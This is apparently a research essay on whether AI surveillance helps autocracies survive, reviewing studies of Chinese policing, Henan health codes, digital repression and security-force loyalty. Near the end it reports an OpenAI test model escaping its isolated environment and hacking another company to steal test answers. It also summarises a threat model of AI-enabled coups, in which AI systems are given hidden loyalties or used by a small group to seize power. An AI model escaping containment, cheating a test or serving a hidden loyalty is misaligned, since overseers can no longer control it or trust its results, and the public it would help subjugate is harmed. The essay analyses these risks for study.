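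Anastasopoulos and Lian also think that much of the obedience AI produces depends on a bluff. They compare it to the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's prison design in which one guard could watch any inmate at any moment. Inmates would behave because they could never tell whether the guard was watching them. Similarly, people who believe that the state sees everything will censor themselves even when nobody is watching. The ruler has to do almost nothing to get this obedience, but it may not last once people see the system fail. Iran's street cameras, for example, did not prevent the uprising of January 2026, which the government put down with live ammunition.

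To explain how the bluff might collapse, they cite research in which people became less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. But ignoring a computer's advice is much safer than ignoring the police. People may keep fearing a system they know is unreliable, because they cannot predict whom it will pick next.

### The Henan health codes

In April 2022, four small banks in the Chinese province of Henan stopped letting customers withdraw money. Thousands of people across China lost access to their savings, and some travelled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand their money back.

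At the time, everyone in China needed a health code, a coloured signal on a phone app, to travel or enter public places. A green code allowed free movement, while a red one was supposed to mean that the person had Covid or had been close to someone who did. Luo (2022) reported in June that bank customers had left home with green codes that turned red when they scanned in at Zhengzhou's main railway station.

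An official investigation found that two local officials had ordered the change and three others had carried it out. According to China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*, they gave red codes to 1,317 customers, 446 in Henan and 871 elsewhere. One of the two who gave the order lost his posts, the other was demoted, and the remaining three received demerits. A national health official said publicly that the codes were only for epidemic control.

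The findings did not explain how the officials got the names of the banks' customers, according to Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*. One customer told the news site that the codes of four relatives registered at her address had also turned red. All five codes went back to green later that day, after heavy press coverage.

Three weeks after the punishments, red health codes appeared again. Jia Mei, a 39-year-old homemaker in Shandong province, woke on 8 July to a red code, though she had not left her city. It turned green within minutes of her calling Zhengzhou's city hotline. Zhengzhou's data bureau blamed a system upgrade, according to Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022). Many bank customers suspected the red codes were a warning, because around 400 of them had been planning to arrive in Zhengzhou that day.

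On 10 July more than 1,000 people protested outside the central bank's branch in the city, according to Sixth Tone's *After Protest, Henan Promises Payments to Small Depositors First* (2022). Security personnel dragged people away and beat some of them. The next day the province's banking regulator promised to start repaying customers with deposits of up to 50,000 yuan, about $7,400.

Anastasopoulos and Lian use this as their clearest example of officials manipulating the health codes. It supports several of their points. Local officials misused a national system for their own purposes, the misuse became a scandal that the authorities had to deal with, and the red codes did not stop the protest. The codes may have made the protest smaller, since nobody knows how many customers stayed at home.

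But the officials already had a list of people with a reason to protest, and they used software to restrict them one by one, including 871 who were not in the province. No algorithm mistook these people for a threat, so the case has little to do with base rates. A supporter of the entrenchment argument could cite the episode as an early and clumsy version of what AI will let governments do well.

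### Errors that a dictator can live with

We can use base rates to estimate how many harmless people a system will flag, but not how much the ruler will mind. Pan argues that Chinese officials have strong reasons to avoid missing a threat and will tolerate many false positives, even mass internment, to avoid it. Stalin's secret police had far worse information than any modern government has. In *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents*, Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2011) use Soviet archives to test a model in which a dictator who cannot identify his real enemies imprisons and kills people, knowing that some of them are not enemies.

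Xinjiang is a recent example. Chinese police there used a system that combined data about residents, often without their knowledge, and flagged those it rated as potentially threatening, according to Human Rights Watch's *China* (2018). In one week of June 2017, the system flagged 24,412 "suspicious" people in the south of the region, according to a leaked police bulletin in Inkyfada's *China Cables IJOP Daily Bulletin 14* (2019). The list was long and most people on it were harmless, as the arithmetic predicts. The police still sent 15,683 of them, about two-thirds, to "education and training", the official name for internment, and criminally detained 706 more. They put another 2,096 under preventive surveillance, according to The Irish Times' *China Cables*.

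Pan says that whether this provokes a dangerous backlash depends on how many people it affects. The lockdowns of 2022 disrupted daily life for a large part of the population. She doubts there will be much opposition if most people see only less street crime and the false positives fall on a small group. In the million-person example, 99% accuracy would harm 1% of the population, and a ruler might get away with that if the 1% belonged to an unpopular minority.

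A ruler can also limit the backlash from each mistake. The ruler could respond to a flag with a quiet travel ban or closer automated monitoring instead of an arrest. Someone who never learns about the monitoring has nothing to resent. More accurate AI would also reduce backlash by making fewer mistakes. Roberts makes this point and regards it as a danger, since it could strengthen the surveillance system.

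A government may not need to search the whole population if it concentrates on people with a history of dissent, as Roberts sees China doing. Suppose the police watch 1,000 known activists, of whom 100 are planning a protest this month. A system that is 99% accurate in both directions would flag 99 of the planners and only nine of the others. The same software that was nearly useless on a million people works well here because the base rate is one in ten. Anastasopoulos and Lian concede that AI can help authoritarian rulers identify people they already know about, but say it is far less reliable at finding new suspects among millions of ordinary citizens.

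That concession may be enough for a ruler who mainly fears established opposition groups, but it helps less against people who had no quarrel with the government until something happened to them. Jia Mei, for example, would probably not have been on a list of known dissidents before her bank froze her savings.

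## What surveillance has done to protest and regime survival

Chinese police have been buying facial recognition since at least 2013, long enough to check whether places with more of it have had less unrest.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues compared China's prefectures, which usually consist of a city and the land around it. They searched 2,997,105 government contracts for purchases from 7,837 facial recognition companies and found 28,023 signed by police and other security agencies. One was a 2018 contract with a city police department in Heilongjiang province for a system covering at least 30 million people.

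Their figures on unrest come from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports around the world. It lists 9,267 events in China between 2014 and 2020. Protests make up only about a quarter of the unrest in their summary figures. The rest is demands, such as calls for policy changes, and threats, such as to boycott something.

Police bought more AI in the three months after local unrest, which makes the effect of AI hard to measure. If police buy the most AI where there is the most unrest, a simple comparison could make AI appear to cause it.

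Beraja and colleagues got around this problem by using the weather, which can affect unrest but is outside police control. Rain can keep people at home, and extreme weather can cause hardship that brings them out. The researchers took 18 weather measurements, such as rainfall, wind and visibility, and used a statistical procedure to pick the combinations that best predicted unrest. Weather alone was a poor predictor, but it became useful when they combined it with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day, presumably because dry weather makes no difference if nobody was thinking of protesting.

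They then tested whether weather that usually goes with unrest had a smaller effect where the police already owned more AI. In simplified form, their model is:

unrest = *a* × AI + *b* × weather + *c* × (AI × weather)

*AI* is the number of police AI contracts signed by the end of the previous quarter, and *weather* is the amount of unrest predicted from the weather. The model also adjusts for lasting differences between prefectures and for changes that affect the whole country. All quantities are in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely each one varies. If AI suppresses unrest, *c* should be negative.

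The baseline estimates are 0.92 for *b* and −0.23 for *c*. Beraja and colleagues also ran the model with a combined measure of AI and high-resolution cameras. The table shows how much unrest rises when the weather becomes one standard deviation more favourable to it:

| What the local police own | Rise in unrest (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Average amount of AI | 0.92 |
| One standard deviation more AI | 0.69 |
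| Average on the combined measure of AI and cameras | 0.91 |
| One standard deviation more on the combined measure | 0.34 |

Extra AI reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter, and AI with cameras reduced it by more than half. Cameras without AI had no clear effect.

This does not mean that AI reduced unrest by a quarter. The estimate for *a* is only −0.008, so in average weather, places with a lot of police AI had almost as much unrest as other places. On the combined measure, *a* is 0.25, so in average weather the best-equipped places had more unrest, probably because of where police choose to buy AI. These results therefore can't show how much unrest AI prevents in total.

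The estimate is also imprecise. For AI alone, it narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, though it meets it when the model adjusts for population. The result for AI with cameras is stronger. Unrest was very unevenly distributed, with an average of 2.4 events per prefecture per quarter but a standard deviation of 18.5, so a few turbulent cities could account for much of the pattern.

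Beraja and colleagues tested whether their result might simply reflect that cities that buy AI are better run. In a placebo test, they repeated the analysis with AI bought by public banks, hospitals, schools and other bodies outside the security services. This AI should have no effect if the result comes from policing. The estimate for *c* was −0.04 and not statistically significant. That is reassuring, although the estimate for police AI is so imprecise that the difference between the two could still be due to chance. Differences in past unrest did not explain the result either, and adjusting for police hiring barely changed it.

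Relying on news reports is a weakness in a country that censors its media. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have mostly allowed reports of local unrest, and that other sources, such as Radio Free Asia, give similar counts. Even so, a city that tightened its surveillance and its control of local reporters at the same time would look calmer than it was. The data also end in 2020, before police could use large language models to read people's messages, so they are mostly evidence about facial recognition.

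Beraja and colleagues measured local unrest under a single government that did not fall, so they could not observe whether AI made it last longer. The claim in their abstract that AI innovation "entrenches the regime" therefore goes further than their evidence. They say in a footnote that they do not think China's political stability comes mainly from AI, or at least not "yet".

They also found that repression can fund better technology. Companies that won a police contract after a period of high local unrest had released about ten more software products two years later, an increase of 49%. Some of the extra products were for commercial customers. This suggests a cycle in which unrest leads to contracts, contracts lead to better AI, and better AI helps the police control unrest, though the evidence for the last step is the weakest.

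### More arrests and slower growth in welfare

Surveillance can also affect people who never protest. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) considers a ruler who cannot tell committed opponents from the mildly discontented. The ruler can spend money on everyone, through clinics, pensions or help for farmers, to give the discontented less reason to join the committed opponents. Once surveillance identifies the committed opponents, it is cheaper to arrest them. Xu therefore predicts that better surveillance will lead to more targeted repression and less spending to co-opt the general public.

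Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a national programme of digital policing that China's Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. The first phase connected population databases to identity-card scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. A local official in Sichuan told Xu that when someone blacklisted for petitioning the authorities booked a ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital, the system notified the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey.

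About 40 prefectures had completed this phase by 2005, and roughly 280 completed it later. Xu compared how spending changed in the two groups. After 2005, counties with the completed system increased their spending on police, prosecutors and courts by 4–12% more than the others, depending on the statistical method. Some of that money would have gone toward fighting ordinary crime.

The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties, in three waves that ended in 2008, 2010 and 2012. For this phase, Xu measured repression more directly, using a list of political prisoners based on reports from human rights organisations. The cameras led to about 0.1 more political arrests per county per year, which Xu describes as almost a doubling because the average was only 0.13. That is about 60 extra arrests a year across all the pilot counties, though the list surely misses many cases.

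By 2017 the pilot counties no longer arrested more people than the others. Xu suggests that the pilot counties may already have locked up most of their dissidents, or that people had learned to hide, but his data cannot show which.

Spending on welfare and agriculture still grew in counties that had completed the first phase, but more slowly. The number of hospital beds also rose in counties with cameras, but was about 2% lower than it would have been without them. The number of schoolchildren hardly changed.

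I find the evidence on arrests more convincing than the evidence on public services.

Arrests followed almost the same trend in both groups of counties before the cameras arrived, which suggests that the cameras caused the later difference. Xu also found that cotton output was about 12% lower, and grain output nearly 5% lower, in the counties with cameras. He treats harvests as a sign of how much local governments invested in farming, but these counties may instead have been urbanising faster, which would also have reduced their harvests.

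### Comparing dictatorships

Neither Chinese study can show whether surveillance keeps a regime in power, because all the counties and prefectures have the same regime. Frantz and colleagues compared dictatorships around the world between 2001 and 2017. They built an index of digital repression from experts' ratings of six practices:

- censoring social media
- monitoring social media
- shutting down social media
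- filtering the internet
- shutting down the internet
- replacing popular platforms with ones that the government controls

A government could score highly on the index without any AI, since switching off the internet takes little technology. The index therefore covers many more tools than the ones that worry Amodei.

When a dictatorship raised its digital repression score by one point, a little more than one standard deviation, the chance of at least one protest in the following year fell by four to six percentage points. The average chance was 58%, so most dictatorships would still face protests. Cambodia is the main example. Its government temporarily blocked Facebook in 2013, set up a "Cyber War Team" to monitor the internet in 2014, and gave itself power over telecoms companies in 2015. The number of protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. But the government had also used brute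 force against protesters, so it is hard to say how much of the fall digital repression caused.

More digital repression was also associated with more torture and political killing. Frantz and colleagues think that surveillance makes violence more useful, even to a government that can prevent protests, because it shows the police whom to target. The Egyptian authorities installed software on dissidents' phones to read their files and emails and track their movements, and arrested at least 33 opposition figures as a result.

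The findings on regime survival are much weaker. Across dictatorships, each extra point on the index was associated with a 1.3-percentage-point lower annual risk of collapse. That would be a large effect, since the average risk was 3.8%. But the result was not statistically significant when Frantz and colleagues used two other standard methods. Dictatorships that repress more online may also differ in other ways that help them survive, such as having a stronger ruling party. When the researchers looked at changes within each dictatorship, which removes such lasting differences, the effect was close to zero and not statistically significant.

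This doesn't prove that digital repression has no effect on survival, because only 41 regimes collapsed in the period. Suppose half the dictatorships used a lot of digital repression, and that this cut their risk of collapse by a quarter. We might then see 15 collapses among them and 20 among the rest. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time, so a study of this size could easily miss a real effect.

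A high score does not guarantee that a regime will survive. Tunisia's old regime had the third-highest average score of all the dictatorships in the study, behind only North Korea and Turkmenistan, but protesters brought it down in 2011.

### Why less protest may not mean a longer-lived regime

Most protests do not threaten the government. Dictatorships in this period faced at least one protest in 58% of years but collapsed in fewer than 4%. If surveillance mainly prevents small protests over wages or land, it could make protests much rarer while hardly affecting the regime's chances of survival.

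Even if surveillance prevented dangerous protests, regimes would still fall in other ways. Protests removed about 23% of the autocracies that fell in this period. If surveillance halved the risk of removal by protest and changed nothing else, the total risk of collapse would fall from 3.8% to about 3.4% a year. At a constant risk, the average regime would last about 30 years instead of 26. By Frantz and colleagues' count, elections removed about as many regimes as protests did, often after protests. If surveillance also halved the risk of removal by election, the average would rise to about 34 years, a substantial gain for the ruler but far from permanent rule.

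Surveillance could also create new risks for rulers. They learn from small protests what people are angry about, and a government that prevents them all may not learn of a serious grievance until it has spread. If Xu is right about welfare, surveillance also gives governments a reason to spend less on keeping ordinary people content. This would save money while the surveillance worked, but more people would be willing to join a protest if it failed.

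A regime could also become safer even if the number of protests does not fall. Local protests are much less dangerous to it if the police can stop people in different cities from joining forces. A count of protests would not show this change if it gave a wage dispute at one building site the same weight as a march across several provinces.

### When surveillance provokes protest

Surveillance can make people angry enough to protest. In *Does State Repression Spark Protests?*, Hager and Krakowski (2022) used formerly secret files from communist Poland to compare communities with different numbers of secret police officers. Communities with more officers were more likely to organise protests, though they committed less sabotage.

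The secret police might have sent more officers to places that were already rebellious. To help separate the effect of surveillance from its causes, Hager and Krakowski used the postings of Catholic priests who spied for the police. They argue that these postings did not depend on how rebellious a community already was.

Their explanation is that widespread spying angered people and gave them a reason to show publicly which side they were on, because silence in a town full of informers can look like collaboration. Protesters avoided sabotage because they wanted bystanders and the authorities to see that their aims were political.

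It is unclear how far this applies to AI. People in a Polish town could resent a particular officer or suspect a particular neighbour, but they may not notice software that scans their messages. AI might therefore provide the same information and provoke less anger. But people do sometimes notice digital surveillance. The bank customers in Henan whose health codes turned red knew what had happened to them, and more than 1,000 people still protested a few weeks later. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) suggest in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* that constant surveillance and censorship may also erode trust in the government, which could make protest more likely.

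### Counting protests in China

Carrozza and colleagues think China's experience casts doubt on how well digital control works. They point out that recorded dissent kept rising even as surveillance became more advanced, though they accept that surveillance may be preventing some protests.

Their evidence comes from Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor* (2026), which has logged protests and other acts of dissent since June 2022 using news reports, civil society groups and Chinese social media. The Monitor recorded 5,343 events in 2025, up 44% from 3,704 in 2024, according to a summary titled *Protests, censorship increase as labor disputes over unpaid wages reach new peak*. Kevin Slaten, who leads the Monitor's research and is one of Carrozza's co-authors, is quoted in Tibetan Review as saying, "Real-world protests are much higher than what we capture".

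The trend then reversed. The Monitor recorded 846 events between April and June 2026, 45% fewer than a year earlier. *中國「異見」遍地開花！* (吳, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, reports 948 events in the next quarter, 33% fewer than a year earlier.

The count may have fallen even though just as many people were protesting. In February 2026 China's internet regulator told social media platforms to remove or hide content that "incites negative feelings". Freedom House estimates that the number of protest posts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, was about 50% lower from March to June than in the year before the campaign. Douyin is a major source for the count, so losing half of these posts could explain much of the fall.

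The increase in 2025 is also hard to interpret. China's property crisis and slow economy gave people more reasons to protest, so the number of protests could have risen even if surveillance was preventing many others. A national total does not show how many there would have been without surveillance. *AI-tocracy* comes closer to showing this because it compares places within China. Its findings are compatible with a rising total, because police AI could have reduced unrest in some cities while economic problems increased it everywhere.

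Most of these protests don't challenge the Communist Party. In the second quarter of 2026, homeowners led 36% of them and workers led 24%. More than half of the homeowners' protests were about the companies that manage their buildings. The Party could face thousands of such disputes every year and remain secure.

However, some protests become political very quickly. In August 2025 a video showed teenagers bullying a girl in Jiangyou, Sichuan. Hundreds of people gathered outside a government building because they thought the authorities had done too little. After the police cracked down, thousands came out that evening, and some chanted "give us back democracy". In Chongqing in June 2026, animal lovers protested against a man who had adopted cats and dogs and killed them. The police detained some protesters on the first day, which brought more people out, and the protest lasted four days.

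Freedom House has found at least 30 large protests of this kind since 2024. They are hard to stop through preventive repression, because many participants probably had no plan to protest until the news broke. But the police ended both protests, and neither became a national movement.

### The 2022 protests and Iran's uprising

Chinese people organised across the country in 2022 despite surveillance. In October, Peng Lifa hung banners criticising Xi Jinping from a bridge in Beijing. Months of growing anger about Covid lockdowns led to the "white paper" protests, in which people in many places directly criticised the national leadership and the political system. The government soon abandoned its zero-Covid policy.

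Both sides can cite this episode. Surveillance and censorship did not prevent the most openly political protests China had seen in years, and the government changed a policy that Xi had strongly defended. But the regime survived and could still punish individuals. Peng received a nine-year prison sentence, according to CIVICUS Monitor.

Street cameras did not prevent Iran's uprising of January 2026, which ended in mass killing by the security forces. This fits Frantz and colleagues' finding that digital repression tends to accompany violence instead of replacing it. Surveillance may have helped the authorities identify protesters, but the outcome depended on whether the security forces would fire on crowds.

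### What could settle the question

Researchers can't easily tell whether advanced surveillance AI helps dictatorships survive, because governments choose when to buy it. *AI-tocracy* shows that Chinese police buy more of it after unrest. If a worried ruler buys a system and then falls, the system may have failed, or it may have delayed a collapse that was already coming. The ideal experiment would give the technology to a random half of the world's dictatorships and compare how long the regimes lasted, but nobody can run it.

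Even an ideal experiment would be slow to show whether AI helps autocracies survive. Suppose AI reduced the risk of collapse from 4% to 3% a year. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 10,600 years of data, counting each regime's years separately. With today's 92 autocracies, that would take about 115 years. If AI halved the risk to 2%, it would still take about 25 years, during which the technology would change many times.

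A more realistic study would look for governments that got these systems earlier or later for reasons unrelated to unrest. A factory delay or an export ban might hold up delivery to one country but not to a similar one. Researchers could then compare the two countries while only one had the systems. They would need to record protests, coups and lost elections separately, since AI might reduce one risk and increase another.

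Researchers would also need a way to count protests that did not depend on posts the government could delete. Satellite images might show large crowds, and interviews with people who had left the country might reveal smaller protests. They would still have to find out when each system started working and what the police used it for, which few dictatorships would tell them.

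## Whether rulers could do without soldiers, police and officials

A ruler can use surveillance to learn who is planning a protest, but still needs people to make the arrests and to disperse any crowd that gathers. Iran's security forces obeyed in January 2026, but in other uprisings security forces have held back and the regime has fallen. Amodei thinks advanced AI could end rulers' dependence on people for this work, because a ruler could give the orders to machines.

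### When soldiers and police refuse

The Stasi knew a great deal about East Germany's opposition, but that did little to help the government when about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on the evening of 9 October 1989. Thousands of police and soldiers stood ready but held back, and a month later the Berlin Wall opened.

China's rulers met with more obedience that year. Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and a military court sentenced him to five years in prison. Other commanders obeyed, and soldiers killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands. A ruler can survive some refusals if enough units still follow orders.

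In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Campaigns were much more likely to succeed when members of the security forces defected. This doesn't establish how many campaigns succeeded because of defections, since soldiers also change sides when they can see that the government is about to lose.

Soldiers can also remove a ruler. From the end of the Second World War to the late 1980s, autocrats most often lost power in coups by regime insiders, as the political scientist Steven Feldstein told the Human Rights Foundation. Many dictators therefore prefer loyal subordinates to able ones, since a general who can win a war may also be able to lead a coup. This makes the state govern badly and cope poorly with crises.

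*Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) describes two ways AI might spare rulers this choice. They could use it to monitor their subordinates, which would make able people safer to employ, or to replace their subordinates altogether. Governments can already use AI for monitoring, but replacing most soldiers and police would take much better robots than today's.

### Watching the enforcers

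A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases to find corrupt officials. According to Gunitsky, it flagged 8,700 of them for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored, and Gunitsky suspects this was because it was too effective.

Corrupt officials are fairly easy to identify, because corruption leaves financial records and is common enough that a list of suspects need not be mostly innocent people. Officers who would refuse to fire on a crowd are harder to identify, and may not know themselves that they would refuse until someone gives the order.

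Monitoring could still make a mutiny less likely. A soldier who refuses orders alone will probably go to prison, but may be safe if the whole unit refuses. Soldiers therefore have reason to find out what the others think, but if software reads their messages, they will be reluctant to ask. Because of this preference falsification, each soldier could privately oppose the government and believe that everyone else would obey an order to shoot.

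Civil servants can also obstruct a ruler, and they don't need to act together. Suppose a minister orders a list of everyone who has received money from a foreign charity. One official could delay the work until after an election, another could refuse to sign the list, and a third could leak it to a journalist. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, calls civil servants a neglected source of democratic resilience. They can resist abuses of power because politicians cannot see everything they do or think.

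Nagawa argues that AI is closing this gap. Governments are collecting more data on their own staff, and AI can combine records that used to be kept in separate systems. In the example, it could compare the list of people who opened the minister's file with phone locations and message logs, and narrow the search for the leaker to two or three people. Nagawa says illiberal leaders can now find and punish large numbers of officials they consider disloyal, and wants the laws that protect civil servants updated in response.

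The threat seems greatest to leakers, because they leave a trail. Delay is harder to prove, because an official obstructing an order looks much like one who has too much work. A leader who doesn't mind dismissing some innocent people may not care about the difference, which is why legal protection against dismissal matters more than secrecy. The fate of Zero Trust suggests that officials can sometimes also defend themselves collectively, at least when their local superiors have something to hide.

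Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, doubts that better surveillance is enough to secure a ruler's control, because people still have to enforce the ruler's orders. Lian argues that authoritarian governments still depend on coercion, and that the people who carry it out can shirk, defect or disobey, as can those who would have to punish them. If software detects that one policeman has ignored an order, his colleagues can arrest him, but if the whole station has ignored it, the ruler needs forces from elsewhere.

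Monitoring should therefore work better against isolated dissenters than against widespread refusal. To prevent widespread refusal, it would have to catch the first few dissenters before others join them. East Germany's leaders had perhaps a few hours in Leipzig, too little time to replace thousands of men even with a perfect list of the unreliable ones.

Some punishments need hardly anyone to carry them out, which weakens Lian's argument. A computer can cancel a train ticket, freeze a bank account or turn a health code red. In Henan, five officials were enough to restrict 1,317 bank customers. But when more than 1,000 people protested in Zhengzhou anyway, the authorities needed men to drag them away. Automated punishment works best on people who are still trying to live normally and have something to lose.

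### Replacing them

In March 2022 Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at Russia's Channel One, ran onto the set of the evening news with an anti-war sign. *The AI Autocrat* (Gunitsky and Schneier, 2026) contrasts her with the artificial newsreaders at RT, another Russian state network. RT's head, Margarita Simonyan, said in 2024 that a growing number of its anchors did not exist. She pointed out that they need no salary and cannot be arrested.

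AI anchors also cannot protest on air, but using one that evening would not have stopped Ovsyannikova, who worked behind the scenes and walked into the shot. To rule out such a protest, the channel would also have had to replace its editors and studio staff, or keep them away from the live broadcast.

Governments have announced much larger plans. Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials, "maybe slightly more". In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates promised that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. These are forecasts by politicians who have reason to want to appear modern. Even if the forecasts come true, replacing officials would not give the ruler an automated police force, because most officials handle permits, benefits and taxes.

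Some evidence comes from real police forces. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police agencies that had bought more facial recognition later hired fewer staff and shifted towards skilled desk jobs that complement the technology.

This fits the idea that AI reduces the number of people a ruler needs. If a camera recognises a wanted man, officers don't have to search for him. But someone still has to arrest him, so the ruler can hire fewer people but can't do without them. Better information can also create work for the police, as the extra political arrests in Xu's study suggest.

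In late 2026, robots are still far from taking over these arrests. Mercedes-Benz has tested humanoid robots in its factories, but only for simple logistics work. A police robot would have to search unfamiliar homes, restrain people who fight back, and get up without help when it fell.

Armed drones are much closer to replacing soldiers, and a ruler would not need humanoid robots to kill people in a square. Drones are already essential in the war in Ukraine, although Amodei noted in January 2026 that they were not yet fully autonomous. He imagines swarms of millions or billions of them.

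Drones are a poor substitute for police. They cannot take someone into custody, question a suspect or run a prison. A government that relied on them could watch people or kill them, but it would lose the quiet arrests that make preventive repression attractive. It might still frighten most people into obedience, but it would need crews to repair, arm and recharge the drones until other machines could do that.

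### The people who run the machines

Engineers have to build, maintain and retrain AI systems. Gunitsky and Schneier call these people "digital praetorians", after the guards who were supposed to protect Roman emperors and sometimes replaced them. A ruler cannot easily check the engineers' work, so one of them could change which threats the system reports, or delay a warning by a few hours while a rival's troops approached the capital.

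When IT specialists began to leave Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the government offered them subsidised mortgages and deferments from conscription, and exempted their companies from taxes. Gunitsky attributes this to the fact that a regime cannot know which engineers it will need, so it has to keep all of them.

Depending on engineers to maintain the AI is a weakness, but it may be a smaller one than depending on an army. A ruler can pay and watch 50 engineers far more easily than 50,000 soldiers. The ruler could also divide the work so that no single engineer controlled the whole system, although that would make the system slower and harder to repair. The dependence might disappear if AI could maintain itself. Gunitsky doubts this will happen in the foreseeable future, but mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced it would happen soon.

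Most dictatorships cannot build the best AI, so some of the people they depend on will be foreign. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the giant data centre that the United Arab Emirates is building in Abu Dhabi. In June 2026 a US export order barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut them off for everyone until the end of the month. A ruler whose police relied on either model would suddenly have lost access to it.

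A ruler could avoid that by running a model with public weights, which many Chinese models have. Nobody abroad can switch off a copy that runs on the ruler's own computers. The model would be somewhat weaker, and the ruler would still need chips.

Gunitsky points out that rulers have long hired foreign guards, who have fewer ties to the local population and its factions. In 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid a company run by Erik Prince, an American military contractor, half a billion dollars to form a foreign battalion that could put down revolts. Rulers who fear that their soldiers will not fire on their own people can therefore already reduce that risk without AI by hiring foreigners.

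The machines might not obey either. In *AIs as Modern Genies* (2026), Raghavan and Schneier describe how, in July, OpenAI gave an unreleased model a hacking test in an isolated environment. The model broke out onto the internet and hacked another company to steal the answers, which nobody had intended. A ruler who told an army of such systems to prevent unrest would have to worry about how they might do it.

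### Seizing power with a handful of people

An automated army might also help someone take power in a democracy. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research group Forethought. They argue that anyone who wanted to seize power has always needed other people to cooperate, and that AI could do those people's work instead.

They worry about three developments. A head of government might replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to one person rather than to the law. Someone with access to an AI system during its development might give it a secret loyalty, which it would keep once other institutions relied on it. Or a small group inside a company or government might have sole use of AI far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion and hacking. The group might seize control of military machines, build up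 its own, or gradually weaken elections and courts.

Simple arithmetic shows why the number of people matters. Suppose each person who knows about a plot has a 1% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that *n* people keep the secret is then 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times:

| People who know | Chance that nobody exposes the plot |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 300 | 5% |

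Real conspirators are not independent, since they choose people they trust and one arrest can expose them all. But a plot that needs ten people is much easier to hide than one that needs 300.

Amodei has a similar fear about democracies. They have safeguards against using their armed forces on their own citizens, but a government might get around these with tools that need very few people to operate. He mainly fears "too small a number of 'fingers on the button'", which could let a handful of people run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He suggests more direct oversight, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive.

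Much depends on whether armies and AI companies adopt safeguards, such as requiring several people from different institutions to approve a drone attack, or inspecting AI systems for hidden loyalties. Davidson and colleagues also want AI systems to refuse to help with a coup. If that worked reliably, an automated army might be harder to misuse than a human one, because people can bribe human soldiers or threaten their families. But whoever controlled the machines' training could remove the refusal from all of them at once, while a general who wanted to corrupt human soldiers would have to persuade them separately.

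### A state that does not need its citizens' work

Most governments depend on ordinary citizens as well as on soldiers, police and officials. Citizens produce the country's wealth, pay taxes and can go on strike. If AI did nearly all the work, the government would lose much of its reason to keep them healthy, educated and content. According to the financial site LongPort, *The Adolescence of Technology* similarly argues that democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the whole population. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, in a Georgetown University journal, adds that replacing workers would concentrate wealth and leave civil society less able to resist.

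Oil states are the usual comparison. A government that lives on oil revenue doesn't need to tax its citizens and so, in theory, can ignore them. Michael Ross compared countries in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) and found that those with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. However, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them more autocratic. Many oil states may have been autocratic for other reasons. Norway was already a firmly established democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one.

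Governments funded by oil still pay attention to their citizens. Saudi Arabia's king responded to the Arab uprisings of 2011 by promising about $130 billion in housing, jobs and other benefits. The government did not need to tax most Saudis, but it still feared what they might do. A ruler made rich by AI could buy support in the same way, and might find it cheap. Citizens could then live comfortably but would have little power to object if the payments stopped.

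The comparison could also understate the danger, because an oil state still needs workers. In the autumn of 1978 Iranian oil workers went on strike against the Shah. Production collapsed, the government lost its main source of money, and the Shah fled in January. In an economy run by AI, strikers would have that kind of power only if people were still needed to keep the power stations, chip factories and data centres working.

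## How AI surveillance spreads under elected governments

China took decades to build its surveillance state, but other governments can now buy many of the parts. Carrozza and colleagues argue that AI matters most in these countries. AI had less to add in China, where neighbourhood committees, local officials and police stations already watched the population. Weak democracies usually have nothing like this, and neither do many hybrid regimes, which hold real elections but tilt them in the government's favour. A ready-made package of cameras, facial recognition and software could give these governments a shortcut to powers they could not have built themselves.

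Carrozza and colleagues name Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia among the interested buyers, along with Myanmar's military junta. They also worry that a well-meaning government could leave a facial recognition network to a successor with bad intentions, because the network is hard to remove once officials have connected it to the national identity database.

Their account of China also suggests a limit to this argument. The Communist Party's control still depends on a dense network of people, including neighbourhood committees, which other governments can't buy. A government that buys cameras but has few competent police to respond to what they show may gain little from them. Buying surveillance technology should work best for governments that already have an effective police force and mainly lack information.

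European companies, as well as Chinese ones, sell surveillance technology abroad. In *Looking the Other Way* (2026), Human Rights Watch reports that many of the companies that develop and export this technology are in the European Union, and accuses the EU of failing to prevent sales to governments that violate human rights.

### From fighting crime to watching opponents

Elected governments rarely announce that they are buying surveillance technology to weaken the opposition. Critics fear a more gradual route:

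1. The government buys a tool to deal with crime, terrorism or migration.
2. Officials connect it to other databases.
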